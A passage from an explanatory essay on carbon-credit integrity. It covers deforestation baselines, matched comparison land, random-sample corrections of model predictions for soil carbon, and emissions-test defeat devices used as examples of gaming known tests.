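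New threats can also make a fixed forecast underestimate forest loss. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026) cites World Resources Institute figures showing that fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double the level twenty years earlier. A forecast fitted to clearing between 2002 and 2012 would not have accounted for that increase.

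*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) explains how the four Verra methods differ. VM0006 and VM0009 apply the reference region's rate of loss to the project area in proportion to its size. The more popular VM0007 and VM0015 add a deforestation-risk map. A model fitted to past clearing estimates risk from factors such as slope, soil and distance to roads, and the developer allocates the region's forecast loss to the riskiest map squares first. Only the loss allocated to squares inside the project counts towards its baseline.

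Forest crediting already used machine learning at this step, since the risk model can be a neural network. Different algorithms often produce maps that are equally valid by the usual tests but predict clearing in different places. In an invented example, a region will lose 10,000 hectares a year, and one map places 1,200 of them inside the project while another places 500 there. At 300 tonnes per hectare, choosing the first map adds 210,000 credits a year. VM0007 and VM0015 direct developers to prepare several maps and use the most accurate. This helps, but a map's accuracy across a whole region is weak evidence of its accuracy in the small part inside the project.

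West, Bomfim and Haya tested how much the choice of method matters by calculating baselines for four existing projects under all four methods, varying the options within each method. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. The projects' official baselines were higher than all or most of the recalculated ones.

Four projects are too few to show how often developers choose a method because it yields more credits. Some developers may have believed that their forest was in more danger than its surroundings. But the permitted baselines vary so widely that a developer could multiply the credits several times without falsifying anything. Picking the highest baseline produces the selection effect calculated earlier for soil.

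### Comparing project land with similar land elsewhere

A dynamic baseline uses observed forest loss instead of a forecast. The analyst finds unprotected land that resembled the project area before the project started, then measures how much forest both lose afterwards. The loss on the comparison land becomes the baseline. A fall in beef prices should slow clearing in both places, so the developer gets no credit for that slowdown.

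Mashkouri (2026), in *Restoring Confidence in Carbon Credits*, likens the comparison land to the control group in a drug trial. The comparison is helpful but too generous. A trial assigns patients to groups at random, while developers choose where to put a project, often in remote forest that few people wanted to clear. The analyst has to correct for that by matching, and several choices affect the result:

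- The pool of comparison land can be near the project or spread over the whole country. Nearby land has similar laws and markets, but loggers whom the project displaced may move there, which raises its losses and so the project's credits.
- The analyst decides which variables must match. Forest type, slope, distance to roads, legal status and past clearing are all reasonable, and it is rarely possible to match every one closely.
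- The matching rule may pair each small square of project land with its closest twin, or blend several large areas into a weighted average. The analyst also decides how close a match has to be.
- The years before the project that the analyst uses for matching can include or leave out a burst of clearing.

Two defensible ways of matching a project to comparison areas can give different numbers of credits, as an invented example shows. The project covers 100,000 hectares with 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and there are four possible comparison areas.

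| Land | Distance to nearest road | Yearly loss before the project | Yearly loss during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 km | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Area A | 12 km | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Area B | 13 km | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Area C | 20 km | 0.40% | 0.45% |
| Area D | 22 km | 0.40% | 0.35% |

One analyst matches on distance to roads, since roads are a major cause of clearing, and chooses A and B, which lose 0.55% on average. The project therefore appears to save 250 hectares a year and earns 75,000 credits. Another analyst matches on past clearing and chooses C and D, which lose 0.40% on average. The project then appears to save 100 hectares a year and earns 30,000 credits. An analyst who used both variables would have to decide how much weight to give each, and could get almost any figure in between.

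Software can test thousands of such combinations. Mashkouri, head of machine learning at the carbon company Revalue, reports that its team ran more than 100 experiments to get the most accurate match for one project in Tanzania. That is good practice if the team judged each match only on the years before the project. If anyone could see the resulting credits while choosing, the experiments would become a search for a high baseline. Isometric avoids this problem by choosing the comparison plots itself instead of letting the seller choose.

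Dynamic baselines also create a new way to cheat. Someone who knows where the comparison land is can profit by clearing it.

### What outside studies found

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, applied this kind of comparison to 27 projects in six countries. They built a synthetic control for each site by weighting several comparison areas so that their average past forest loss followed the project's. Of the 26 sites with usable comparisons, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public information, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparisons supported 5.5 million, or about 6%.

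Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. Six of the rebuttal's eleven authors worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and another sat on a Verra advisory group, but some of their objections are strong. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four comparison areas were in savanna. The project was meant to prevent logging and lay entirely within a logging concession, but none of the comparison land did.

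Mitchard and colleagues also showed that the results could depend on a single matching choice. West and colleagues had used a filter that favoured comparison areas with similar clearing around their edges. Removing it reversed the result for seven project areas, including one in Colombia. With the filter, the Colombian project lost 7,000 hectares less forest than its comparison; without it, the project lost 2,500 hectares more.

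West and colleagues had also used a lenient test to accept matches. A match passed if its cumulative forest loss differed from the project's by less than 0.5% of the project area at the end of a trial period before the project. Some projects had lost less than 0.5% of their forest by then, so a match could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 matches failed. These failures are good reason not to trust the estimate for any single project, but they don't show that the average is too low, because a poor match can err in either direction.

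Another objection does predict a low average. If satellite data detect a share d of real clearing and wrongly mark a share f of intact forest as cleared, then for two equal areas

measured difference in loss = true difference × (d − f)

Mitchard and colleagues took d as 0.83 and f as 0.002 for wet tropical forest, which would understate a project's benefit by 17%. Values of 0.19 and 0.08, from a study of drier African forest, would understate it by 89%. Mitchard and colleagues also found calculation errors, including a comparison with the number of credits forecast instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting these errors raised the share of supported credits from 6.1% in the published version to 9.8%.

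*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations covering 44 projects. West is a co-author and two of the evaluations are West's, so the paper is not independent of the dispute, but it also includes other matching methods and other satellite data. Deforestation was lower than on similar land in 36 of the 44 projects, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Certified savings were 4.1 times the independent estimate for the average project and 10.7 times in total, with a 95% range of 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large issuers account for much of the difference. Without the nine largest, the total ratio falls to about 4.

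Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European Union dataset used in three of the six evaluations showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, against 0.17% in the projects' own figures. Inside the projects, therefore, the dataset wasn't missing clearing that the developers' maps had found. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison in the reference regions because the developers' documents didn't report losses there.

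The causes could be examined in detail for only 17 projects. The reference regions were easier to reach than the project areas and initially had less forest. They lost 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% on the matched land, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Using the developers' reference regions instead of matched land accounted for about 57% of the over-crediting, and forward modelling for about 78%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the developers' maps recorded less clearing, which partly offset these effects. The split is uncertain, but both causes are choices that the old methods left to developers.

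*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries with synthetic controls and found support for 13.2% of tradable credits. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets. The studies cover different projects and count credits differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Each found that some projects reduced deforestation, but that most of the credits were not backed by reduced deforestation.

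### Could the studies have missed local factors?

People in the carbon industry also argue that outside researchers miss things a local developer knows. For example, if a company had been about to build a road into the project forest but not into the matched land, the forest would have been in more danger than the satellite data suggested, and the developer's high baseline might have been right.

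Analysts cannot rule out every such factor, but they can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be to close the gap. It would need to differ between the project and the comparison land and also strongly affect clearing. Analysts can then compare the required strength with that of a factor already in the data. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* summarises a 2026 analysis by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that did this for early REDD+ projects. The analysis used accessibility, one of the strongest known drivers of deforestation, as its benchmark.

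For many of the projects, the missing factor would have to be implausibly strong. Swinfield and colleagues say it would need several times the effect of the most influential factor the researchers had measured. This is the best answer so far to the industry's objection, but it does not apply to every project. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues also found that projects reduced deforestation on average and that some deserved more credits than they received. A developer who knows of a planned road should still be able to present the evidence, and a reviewer can then ask whether the road alone could account for the whole gap.

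### Whole jurisdictions and Verra's newer methods

Verra published VM0048 in 2023, and it is replacing the four older methods. Its baseline starts from the average yearly deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over a reference period of five or six years. Data providers with no direct stake in the credits do the analysis. ART TREES, a separate standard for jurisdiction-wide programmes, calculates its baseline similarly, and buyers have committed more than $3 billion to credits under it.

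This is an improvement because the developer no longer chooses the reference region. But the baseline is still a forecast from past clearing, and such forecasts are poor. When researchers tested common methods on 2,794 jurisdictions, the typical forecast was off by 78% of the actual deforestation rate.

Governments can also choose when to join. A jurisdiction that has just had several years of heavy clearing will have a high baseline, and clearing may then fall without any new policy. Researchers who examined every eligible jurisdiction in 2026 found that two simple measures predicted more than 30% of the baseline errors. Governments that used these measures to decide whether to enrol could generate millions of credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. The researchers found no systematic evidence that any government had done so.

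They did find that deforestation rose temporarily in about half of the enrolled jurisdictions just before crediting began. Landowners may have been clearing forest before new restrictions arrived. Whatever the motive, a rise within the reference period inflates the baseline. If a state normally loses 10,000 hectares a year, but landowners clear 15,000 in the last of five reference years, the average used as the baseline becomes 11,000. If clearing then returns to normal, the state will earn credits for 1,000 hectares a year, or 300,000 credits at 300 tonnes per hectare, without reducing deforestation below its normal level.

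VM0048 uses a risk map to allocate each project its share of the jurisdiction's baseline, and Verra has released these maps for six jurisdictions. Sharing one map prevents each developer from choosing the most profitable one, but Swinfield and colleagues warn that the allocation still relies on the kind of forward spatial modelling that contributed to past over-crediting. A reviewer should check how well the map predicted clearing near the project, using data from years that its makers didn't use to build it.

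Verra has moved further from forecasts for other forest projects. Its methodologies for tree planting (VM0047) and improved forest management (VM0045) can compare a project with matched land observed over the same years. Swinfield and colleagues want credits for avoided deforestation to be issued only after this kind of comparison.

### Where AI helps with the baseline

AI makes that proposal more practical. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, a post by one of Swinfield's co-authors, reports that the team once needed months to analyse a single area. General-purpose models trained on satellite images should make the same analysis very cheap, so an independent body could compare every project with similar land and update the results as new images arrive. Better maps also show small clearings sooner and improve the estimate of carbon per hectare.

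A model that predicts standing carbon can be trained on measurements from forest plots, but there are no correct answers for training a model to predict a project's baseline. More images and computing power can improve the match between the project and comparison land on everything the analyst records. They can't show what would have happened on the project's land without the project, or reveal differences missing from the data.

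The analyst can still test the matching method where the answer is known. In a placebo test, the analyst pretends that unprotected forests had projects, matches them in the same way, and checks whether the matched land predicts their actual losses. The errors should average close to zero, and their spread indicates how far off a real project's baseline could be. In the example with four comparison areas, suppose the placebo errors are typically 0.15 percentage points a year. That is 150 hectares, or 45,000 credits, which is more than the whole claim under the second match and more than half the claim under the first.

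## Checking a model against an independent random sample

A verifier can measure a model's average error at randomly chosen places and use it to correct the total, rather than passing or failing the model. The corrected figure is right on average even if the model is poor or the developer chose it for its high total. On the example farm, sampling 400 spots would cost a few per cent of the credits' value. The method stops working if the developer can find out the sample locations in advance or keep trying until the result is favourable.

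### The procedure

To check the example farm, a verifier would:

1. Write down the question. Here it is the average change in soil carbon per hectare, to a depth of 30 centimetres, over all 10,000 enrolled hectares between two stated dates.
2. Freeze the model. The developer hands over the code, the input data and a prediction for every square of the map. The verifier records a digital fingerprint of the files, which would reveal any later change.
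3. Draw locations at random from the whole farm, after the freeze.
4. Measure the carbon at those locations directly, following a fixed protocol.
5. Subtract the prediction from the measurement at each location and average the differences.
6. Add this average to the model's average for the whole farm, and state the uncertainty.

For a turbine, the verifier would randomly select operating hours instead of places. A crew that measured the stack during 30 of these hours would sometimes test during a start-up or at part load, conditions that the yearly audit under Performance Specification 16 leaves out.

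Nobody can go back and core soil as it was five years ago, so an independent crew could core 2,000 random spots at the start and store the dried soil. Five years later, once the developer has frozen the model, the verifier draws 400 of those spots and the crew cores them again. Checking each map against its own fresh sample is also possible but less precise. If each map's errors have a standard deviation of 15 tonnes per hectare, as assumed earlier, and are unrelated between the two maps, 400 cores at each date give the change a standard error of 1.06 tonnes per hectare. Returning to the same 400 spots reduces this to 0.5, assuming the errors in the predicted change have a standard deviation of 10.

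### Why a poor model does no harm

For any model at all,

true average = average prediction over every square + average of (measured − predicted) over every square

because the predictions cancel. The developer can calculate the first term exactly by running the model on the whole map. The second term would require a core in every square, so the verifier estimates it from the sample:

corrected average = average prediction over the whole area + average of (measured − predicted) in the sample

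If every square has the same chance of selection, the averages of all the samples the verifier could have drawn will themselves average to the true value. Suppose a broken model predicts a gain of 100 tonnes everywhere on a farm that gained 1.5. The measured gains minus the predicted gains will average about −98.5, and adding that to the prediction gives a corrected figure of about 1.5.

The standard error of the corrected average is

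√(1 − n/N) × S / √n

where n is the number of spots sampled, N is the number of squares on the map and S is the standard deviation of the differences. With 400 spots out of a million squares, the first factor is practically 1.

Unlike VT0014's uncertainty deduction, the formula does not need an estimate of how errors at neighbouring places are related. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that the correction stays unbiased however the errors cluster on the map, provided the verifier knows each location's chance of being sampled. The guidelines for mapmakers in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) likewise attribute the validity of such a check to random sampling rather than to assumptions about the model.

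A model narrows the interval if its errors vary less than the carbon does, but a bad model can make the interval wider than the cores alone would. To prevent that, the verifier can multiply the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the sample. With the best weight, a correlation of r between predicted and measured values reduces the number of cores needed by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 by 9%. The correlation may be low for changes in soil carbon, so on many farms the estimate could still depend mostly on the cores.

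### Fifty years of the same formula

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator and published it in 1976. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought it to machine learning and extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. That paper acknowledges the link to survey sampling, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical for an average. The weighted version also has an older counterpart in survey statistics.

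In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,596 parcels of Amazon land with reliable records of deforestation between 2000 and 2015. They treated the records as known for only a few parcels and used a satellite model's predictions for the rest. Relying on the predictions alone gave a narrow confidence interval that missed the true rate. When they used the known parcels to correct the predictions, 21 were enough to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the model. Showing that deforestation occurred is easier than estimating its rate closely enough to issue credits, which would take far more parcels.

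*From Weather to Enhanced Weathering* (2026) has results closer to carbon crediting. It studies enhanced weathering, which means spreading crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide as it breaks down. On three heavily sampled fields, it compares how many samples are needed to estimate a field's average to within half a tonne, with and without a model. Adding the model cut the number from 62 to 44 on one field, and from 24 and 57 to one each on the other two. The single-sample results are less useful than they look because the model happened to be almost exactly right on those two fields. A verifier couldn't have known that beforehand, and one sample can't provide a standard error.

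*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) points out that the difference estimator is exactly unbiased only if the model doesn't depend on the sample. But a developer with few cores may want to train on all of them. Cross-prediction, a later extension, allows this by splitting the cores into, say, five groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the other four. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes versions for weighted, stratified and clustered samples.

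Stratifying means drawing separate samples from parts of the farm, with more cores where the errors vary most. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 on the loam and 16 on the clay (invented figures), the clay should get a third of the cores although it covers a fifth of the land. This needs about 10% fewer cores than sampling in proportion to area, and it shows the model's error on each soil.

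### The example farm, corrected

Recall the developer who tried 20 specifications and submitted the highest, a gain of 2.43 tonnes per hectare. Suppose the verifier remeasures 400 random spots and finds that the model is 0.9 tonnes too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Then

corrected gain = 2.43 − 0.9 = 1.53 tonnes per hectare

standard error = 10 / √400 = 0.5

95% interval = 1.53 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.55 to 2.51

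The correction removes 33,000 credits, worth $990,000, and leaves 56,100. The corrected figure is very close to the true gain in this example, which is 1.5 tonnes.

However, the interval is wide enough to include the developer's original 2.43. An error of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5 isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. If a programme tested the claimed change the way VT0014 tests a stock, the model would pass and the developer would keep all 89,100 credits.

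The better estimate is still 1.53, even though the developer could correctly argue that the sample hasn't proved the model wrong. The correction will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient, but these errors average out across a programme's many projects. Across 100 similar farms with independent samples, the margin for the average gain falls from 0.98 to about 0.1 tonnes per hectare. A programme that corrects only statistically significant errors leaves most of the smaller biases in its total.

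### What the cores cost

Farming Ahead's *The business case for carbon farming* (2021), an Australian workshop manual, quotes A$44 for a laboratory carbon test and A$30 for the labour of taking a sample. It also gives figures from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, of A$70 per sample plus a fixed A$2,000 for fieldwork. At the first two prices, a combined A$74 a core, taking and testing cores at 400 spots on two dates costs about A$59,000. That is less than 4% of the $1.65 million the farm's credits are worth, even if Australian dollars are counted as US dollars.

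| Spots measured twice | 95% margin (tonnes per hectare) | Margin in credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±1.96 | ±72,000 | A$15,000 |
| 400 | ±0.98 | ±36,000 | A$59,000 |
| 1,600 | ±0.49 | ±18,000 | A$237,000 |
| 6,400 | ±0.25 | ±9,000 | A$947,000 |

These prices are nearly six years old and probably too low for this job. The labour figure assumes four samples an hour, which is optimistic for random points spread over 10,000 hectares. *Soil Sampling Methodology and Economics* (Morton, 2025) divides each core into three layers, and testing every layer would triple the laboratory fees. At one core an hour and three layers per core, 400 spots would cost about A$200,000, or 12% of the credits' value. Coring 2,000 spots at the start and storing most of the soil untested would add A$48,000 at the cheaper labour rate.

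A cheaper laboratory method would help only a little. *Rejections Based on Predictive Uncertainty Enable Reliable Routine Soil Spectroscopy* (2026) assumes that estimating a soil sample's carbon from the light it reflects costs 1 to 10 Canadian dollars, not counting sampling, drying and sieving. That estimate is itself a model's prediction, so the verifier would still need conventional tests on some of the cores.

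The margin depends on the number of spots and hardly at all on the size of the farm. A 1,000-hectare farm with the same gain per hectare would still need 400 spots for the same margin, and at the lower prices, those spots would cost about 36% of its credits. Small projects therefore have to accept wide margins or share a sample with other projects.

A fuller analysis by Potash, Bradford and colleagues (2025), *Measure-and-remeasure as an economically feasible approach to crediting soil organic carbon*, found the same economies of scale. They studied projects that measure soil directly on a random subset of fields at both dates, without modelling soil processes. Projects with thousands of fields that measure about 10% of them would probably earn a competitive return within five years. This assumes that commercial farms gain as much carbon as research plots, which is uncertain. Chen (2025),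 in a University of Illinois account of the work, *Research Shows the Economic Feasibility of Large-Scale Carbon Measurement*, adds that small projects may not be profitable.

Aadith Moorthy, chief executive of Boomitra, which sells a satellite-based alternative to soil sampling, is much more pessimistic. In Euromoney's *Next generation tech needed for soil carbon scale up*, Moorthy puts the cost of one sample per 40 acres at more than half the cost of the carbon credit. On the example farm, 40 acres would earn about $2,700 of credits over five years, so a pair of cores would have to cost more than $1,300 to match that estimate. At the Australian prices, a pair costs about A$150. Moorthy's figure could still hold for projects that sample every year, sell credits cheaply or work with many scattered smallholders.

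### Known sites and missing samples

A farmer who knows where the soil cores will come from can spread manure there. Treating a 10-metre square around each of 400 sampling points would cover only four of 10,000 hectares, but it could hide the model's whole error. Sampling protocols can also reveal the sites when nobody intends to cheat. Under *Soil Carbon Stock Monitoring* (2024), from the US Department of Agriculture's Natural Resources Conservation Service, samplers pick a "representative" area and choose the points before going to the field, and the landowner helps to locate buried drains and other structures. This makes the measurements repeatable, but it would be a poor check on a figure that earns the landowner money.

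The remedy is to select the random sampling points as late as possible. Crews need some notice to check for buried cables, so the verifier can name more fields in advance than the crew will visit, then release the coordinates on the day of sampling.

Remeasured spots are harder to protect from selective treatment because the farmer may have watched the crew take the first cores. A farmer might also keep up cover crops only in the fields that have sampling spots. It helps to wait until the end to draw the 400 spots to remeasure from a pool of 2,000, because a farmer who treats 400 spots without knowing which will be drawn would shift the result by only a fifth as much as one who knows. The crew can also core a few fresh spots next to the old ones, but this would reveal only heavy treatment, since neighbouring cores can differ by several tonnes anyway.

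Missing samples can bias the check as much as manure can. Suppose the crew can't reach 80 of the 400 spots because owners refuse access or the ground is flooded. The model overestimates by an average of 0.6 tonnes at the 320 spots the crew reaches and 2.1 tonnes at the other 80. The average error across all 400 is 0.9 tonnes, but the verifier subtracts only 0.6, so the developer keeps 11,000 unearned credits.

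Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this with housing data in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. They made expensive homes up to ten times as likely to enter the sample, then estimated how prices related to income and other factors. Every method they tried gave biased results, including those that ignored the model and used only the sampled homes. If the reason for the gaps is on record, such as distance from a road, the verifier can give more weight to the remote spots the crew did reach, but no weighting can reliably fix gaps that depend on the carbon itself.

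It is better to prevent refusals by making access a condition of enrolment. The verifier should report every missing spot and can count a refused spot as having gained nothing. Crews shouldn't choose their own substitutes. If a spot turns out to be a pond, they should take the next one from a list the verifier drew in advance.

### Clustered cores

Taking ten cores in each of 40 fields saves a lot of driving, but cores from one field often share the same error, as neighbouring forest plots do. For equal groups of m cores whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

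√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten cores per field and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.69, and the interval for the example farm becomes 0.18 to 2.88. A verifier who treated the 400 cores as independent would overstate the precision. The verifier can avoid this by calculating the uncertainty from the 40 field averages, or by visiting more fields and taking fewer cores in each. The verifier still has to choose the fields at random, with known chances of selection.

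Averages can also hide differences between groups of fields. Suppose a model overstates the gain by 1.2 tonnes on fields with cover crops and is accurate on control fields without them. A verifier who calculates one correction from all the cores will subtract the same amount from both groups. That correction cancels out when the programme compares the groups, so the whole 1.2-tonne error remains. Mozer shows that taking more samples doesn't reduce this kind of bias. Calculating a separate correction for each group removes it.

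The correction also assumes that the laboratory's results are accurate. Even, Machmuller and colleagues, in *Guiding methodologies for soil processing & analyses*, sent portions of the same mixed soils to eight laboratories and found notable differences. For one soil, reported inorganic carbon ranged from 0.07% to 5.5%. Such differences can also affect the figure for organic carbon, which some laboratories calculate by subtracting inorganic carbon from the total. If the laboratory or its method changes between the two dates, the difference could look like a gain in carbon. Storing the first cores lets one laboratory test both sets together.

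### Using the same test twice

Once the developer has seen the results from the 400 spots, its engineers can tune the model to match them. The correction then disappears, but the model may still be wrong about the rest of the farm.

To measure the harm from reusing data, Song and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 outside records plus the 1,000 they later used for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate training and test data, the rate stayed close to 90%. Reuse did little harm when they used 23,000 outside records instead of 1,000, so soil projects with few cores are most at risk.

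Sealing the test data prevents the developer from tuning the model to it. Someone other than the developer keeps the measurements, runs the frozen model and releases the average error once. The developer may then use these measurements for training, but another test needs a new sample.

Even fresh samples can give a biased result if the developer chooses which one to submit. If the developer may commission three independent samples of 400 spots and submit the most favourable, the corrected gain will be 0.42 tonnes too high on average, which is worth about 15,500 credits. The programme should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to register each one beforehand. It can also average the results of all the samples, so that another attempt improves the estimate instead of giving the developer another chance to submit a high one.

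Freezing the model still matters, though less than without a correction. Suppose the developer uses the same 400 cores to correct 20 unrelated models and submits the highest corrected total. If each model's predictions vary across the farm with a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, the expected excess is 0.28 tonnes, compared with 0.93 tonnes for the highest of 20 uncorrected totals.

### Why it can't validate a baseline

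A random sample of project land shows only what happened with the project in place. If the example farm's soil would have gained 0.5 tonnes without the project, the verifier would still find a gain of 1.53 tonnes, and the developer would receive 18,000 credits too many. Random plots in a forest have the same limitation.

The exception is a project that assigns its practices at random, as Potash and colleagues propose. If the fields that get cover crops are chosen at random, the untreated fields provide a measured baseline. The developer has to assign the fields at the start and leave some untreated. This design also costs more, because the result is a difference between two groups. Even with 400 spots in each, the standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.71 tonnes. A forest developer can rarely choose at random which areas to protect.

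### Shared benchmark datasets

If each developer tests its model on different land, buyers can't compare the results. *Digital MRV and Carbon Credit Integrity*, a survey by the carbon-market council ICVCM, drew 137 responses around the start of 2026. Respondents proposed that digital MRV providers test their models on the same neutral reference datasets instead of running their own comparisons. Many respondents were developers or technology providers, so the proposal has some support among the companies it would affect. The council hasn't adopted it.

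A shared benchmark would be a cheap way to identify weak models, especially for small developers who can't afford a large sample. But it can't replace sampling on the project's own land. A benchmark for soil credits would also have to include repeated measurements from the same places.

Publishing the data creates another problem, because anyone can train a model on a public dataset and then score well on it. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) uses a CSIRO dataset covering 308 Australian paddocks as a benchmark for language models. It averages each paddock's records into one concentration, so it doesn't test how well models estimate change in soil carbon.

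Who should hold the data is harder to settle. A credit programme has the expertise but earns its income from projects. ICVCM's respondents wanted safeguards against registries that both do the calculations and interpret the rules. Companies already own many soil cores, and *Challenges and opportunities in soil carbon credits*, by the consultancy Carbon Direct, recommends sharing the data from them. Bradford, Eash and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the feasibility of quantifying change in agricultural soil carbon stocks*, want governments, farmers and companies to share their data. Shared company data would help train models, but a company that chooses which fields to contribute could leave out those where its own model does badly.

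A public research agency is probably the best holder of the sample, though it depends on continued government support. The US Department of Agriculture set up the Soil Carbon Monitoring and Research Network under the Inflation Reduction Act, but the network's web page has carried a notice since May 2025 that the site is under review. A fee on every credit programme could pay for several agencies or universities to share the task.

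The holders of the data could publish some of it for training and keep the rest sealed. Providers would submit frozen models, up to a yearly limit, and receive only a score. The holders would regularly replace part of the sealed set. Farmers' locations would also stay private. Repeat soil measurements take years to collect, so the holders would need to start coring well before they retired the old measurements.

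## Comparing reported figures with measurements the reporter does not control

A verifier who takes random cores needs the farmer's permission, and a crew with a probe needs the plant operator's. Satellites, aircraft and portable analysers can often measure emissions without it. The results are usually cruder than a stack test, but the reporting firm can't choose the day of the measurement or tune a model to match it. An analyst can then check whether emissions are higher when the official test is absent:

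gap = (outside reading without the official test / outside reading during it) − 1

A constant percentage error in the outside instrument cancels out of this ratio. Suppose a plant emits 40 units on ordinary days and 32 on test days, and a satellite always reads 20% low (invented figures). The satellite readings are 32 and 25.6, a gap of 25%, the same as with a perfect instrument. When a regulator tightens a limit, an analyst can similarly compare the change in the reported figures with the change in the outside readings.

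The comparison is fair only if the tested and untested periods are otherwise alike. A plant that schedules its tests in mild weather might have a gap between the two for innocent reasons.

The best evidence of how people respond to a known test comes from engines and ordinary instruments, not from AI models.

### Diesel engines and a 20-minute test

In 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the US market for heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to spend more than a billion dollars to settle a federal case. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes the allegation that the engines met the nitrogen oxide limit on EPA's 20-minute test, but that their software altered the emission controls during highway driving, raising emissions to as much as three times the limit. The government counted 1.3 million affected engines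 and put their excess emissions at more than 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone.

Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* adds that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving, while the software used a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. Haulage firms care about fuel costs, so the manufacturers had a commercial reason to use that mode in driving the test didn't cover.

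EPA discovered the problem by testing one of the engines itself. The government alleged that the manufacturers had used illegal defeat devices. Poor test design also contributed, because a city driving test can't limit emissions on highways. The manufacturers settled the following year without a trial, and the settlement required them to pass additional tests.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

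For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable analysers to three diesel vehicles and drove them on highways, city streets and hilly rural roads in California. The California Air Resources Board also tested two of the vehicles in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

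| Vehicle | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads |

Driving on real roads can raise emissions without any cheating, as vehicle C's result on the hills suggests. Cold engines emit more than warm ones, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so this difference should have made the road results look better.

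The results also depended on the road. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. But it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches of highway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so researchers who tested it only there would have found nothing wrong.

Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three vehicles and did not accuse anyone of cheating. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, their results led EPA and CARB to investigate and demand an explanation. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained defeat devices. Neither the manufacturer's routine tests of cars in use nor EPA's laboratory spot checks had revealed a problem.

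Volkswagen's software could detect when a test was under way, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, and a predictable laboratory procedure made this easier.

### Hino's altered and invented tests

The US government alleges that for over a decade the truck-engine maker Hino regularly altered emission test data, obtained data from improperly conducted tests, or made up results for tests it never ran. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Revised Consent Decree* (2025) summarises the complaint, which covers about 105,000 highway engines and 5,700 off-road engines from model years 2010 to 2019. The complaint also alleges undisclosed software functions, including defeat devices.

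The allegation is fraud rather than adaptation to a badly designed test. The decree settles the civil claims without a trial or a general admission, and a separate plea agreement resolves the criminal charges. EPA cancelled the certificates for all the engines in January 2025, and Hino agreed not to contest the cancellation.

Comparing emissions in tested and untested driving can miss invented data. If an engine emits twice the limit both in the laboratory and on the road, the comparison shows no gap, even if the company invented the result on file. To detect this, someone outside the company has to repeat the official test on an engine from ordinary stock and compare the result with the one on file. For a soil model, the equivalent check is for another crew to core a random selection of the developer's sampling points.

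When a regulator discovers a violation late, it has fewer ways to correct it. The parties to the Hino decree agreed that no practical modification could bring the 2010 to 2016 highway engines into compliance without an unacceptable risk of failure. Hino has to offset the excess emissions over the engines' lifetimes instead.

### Pollution on days when the monitors are off

The clearest study of a known schedule covers whole counties. EPA uses monitors to decide whether each county meets the national limits on fine particles, and a county that fails faces costly controls. Many monitors used to run only one day in six, on dates that EPA published a year ahead. This saved money, since a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring, according to EPA's figures from 1993.

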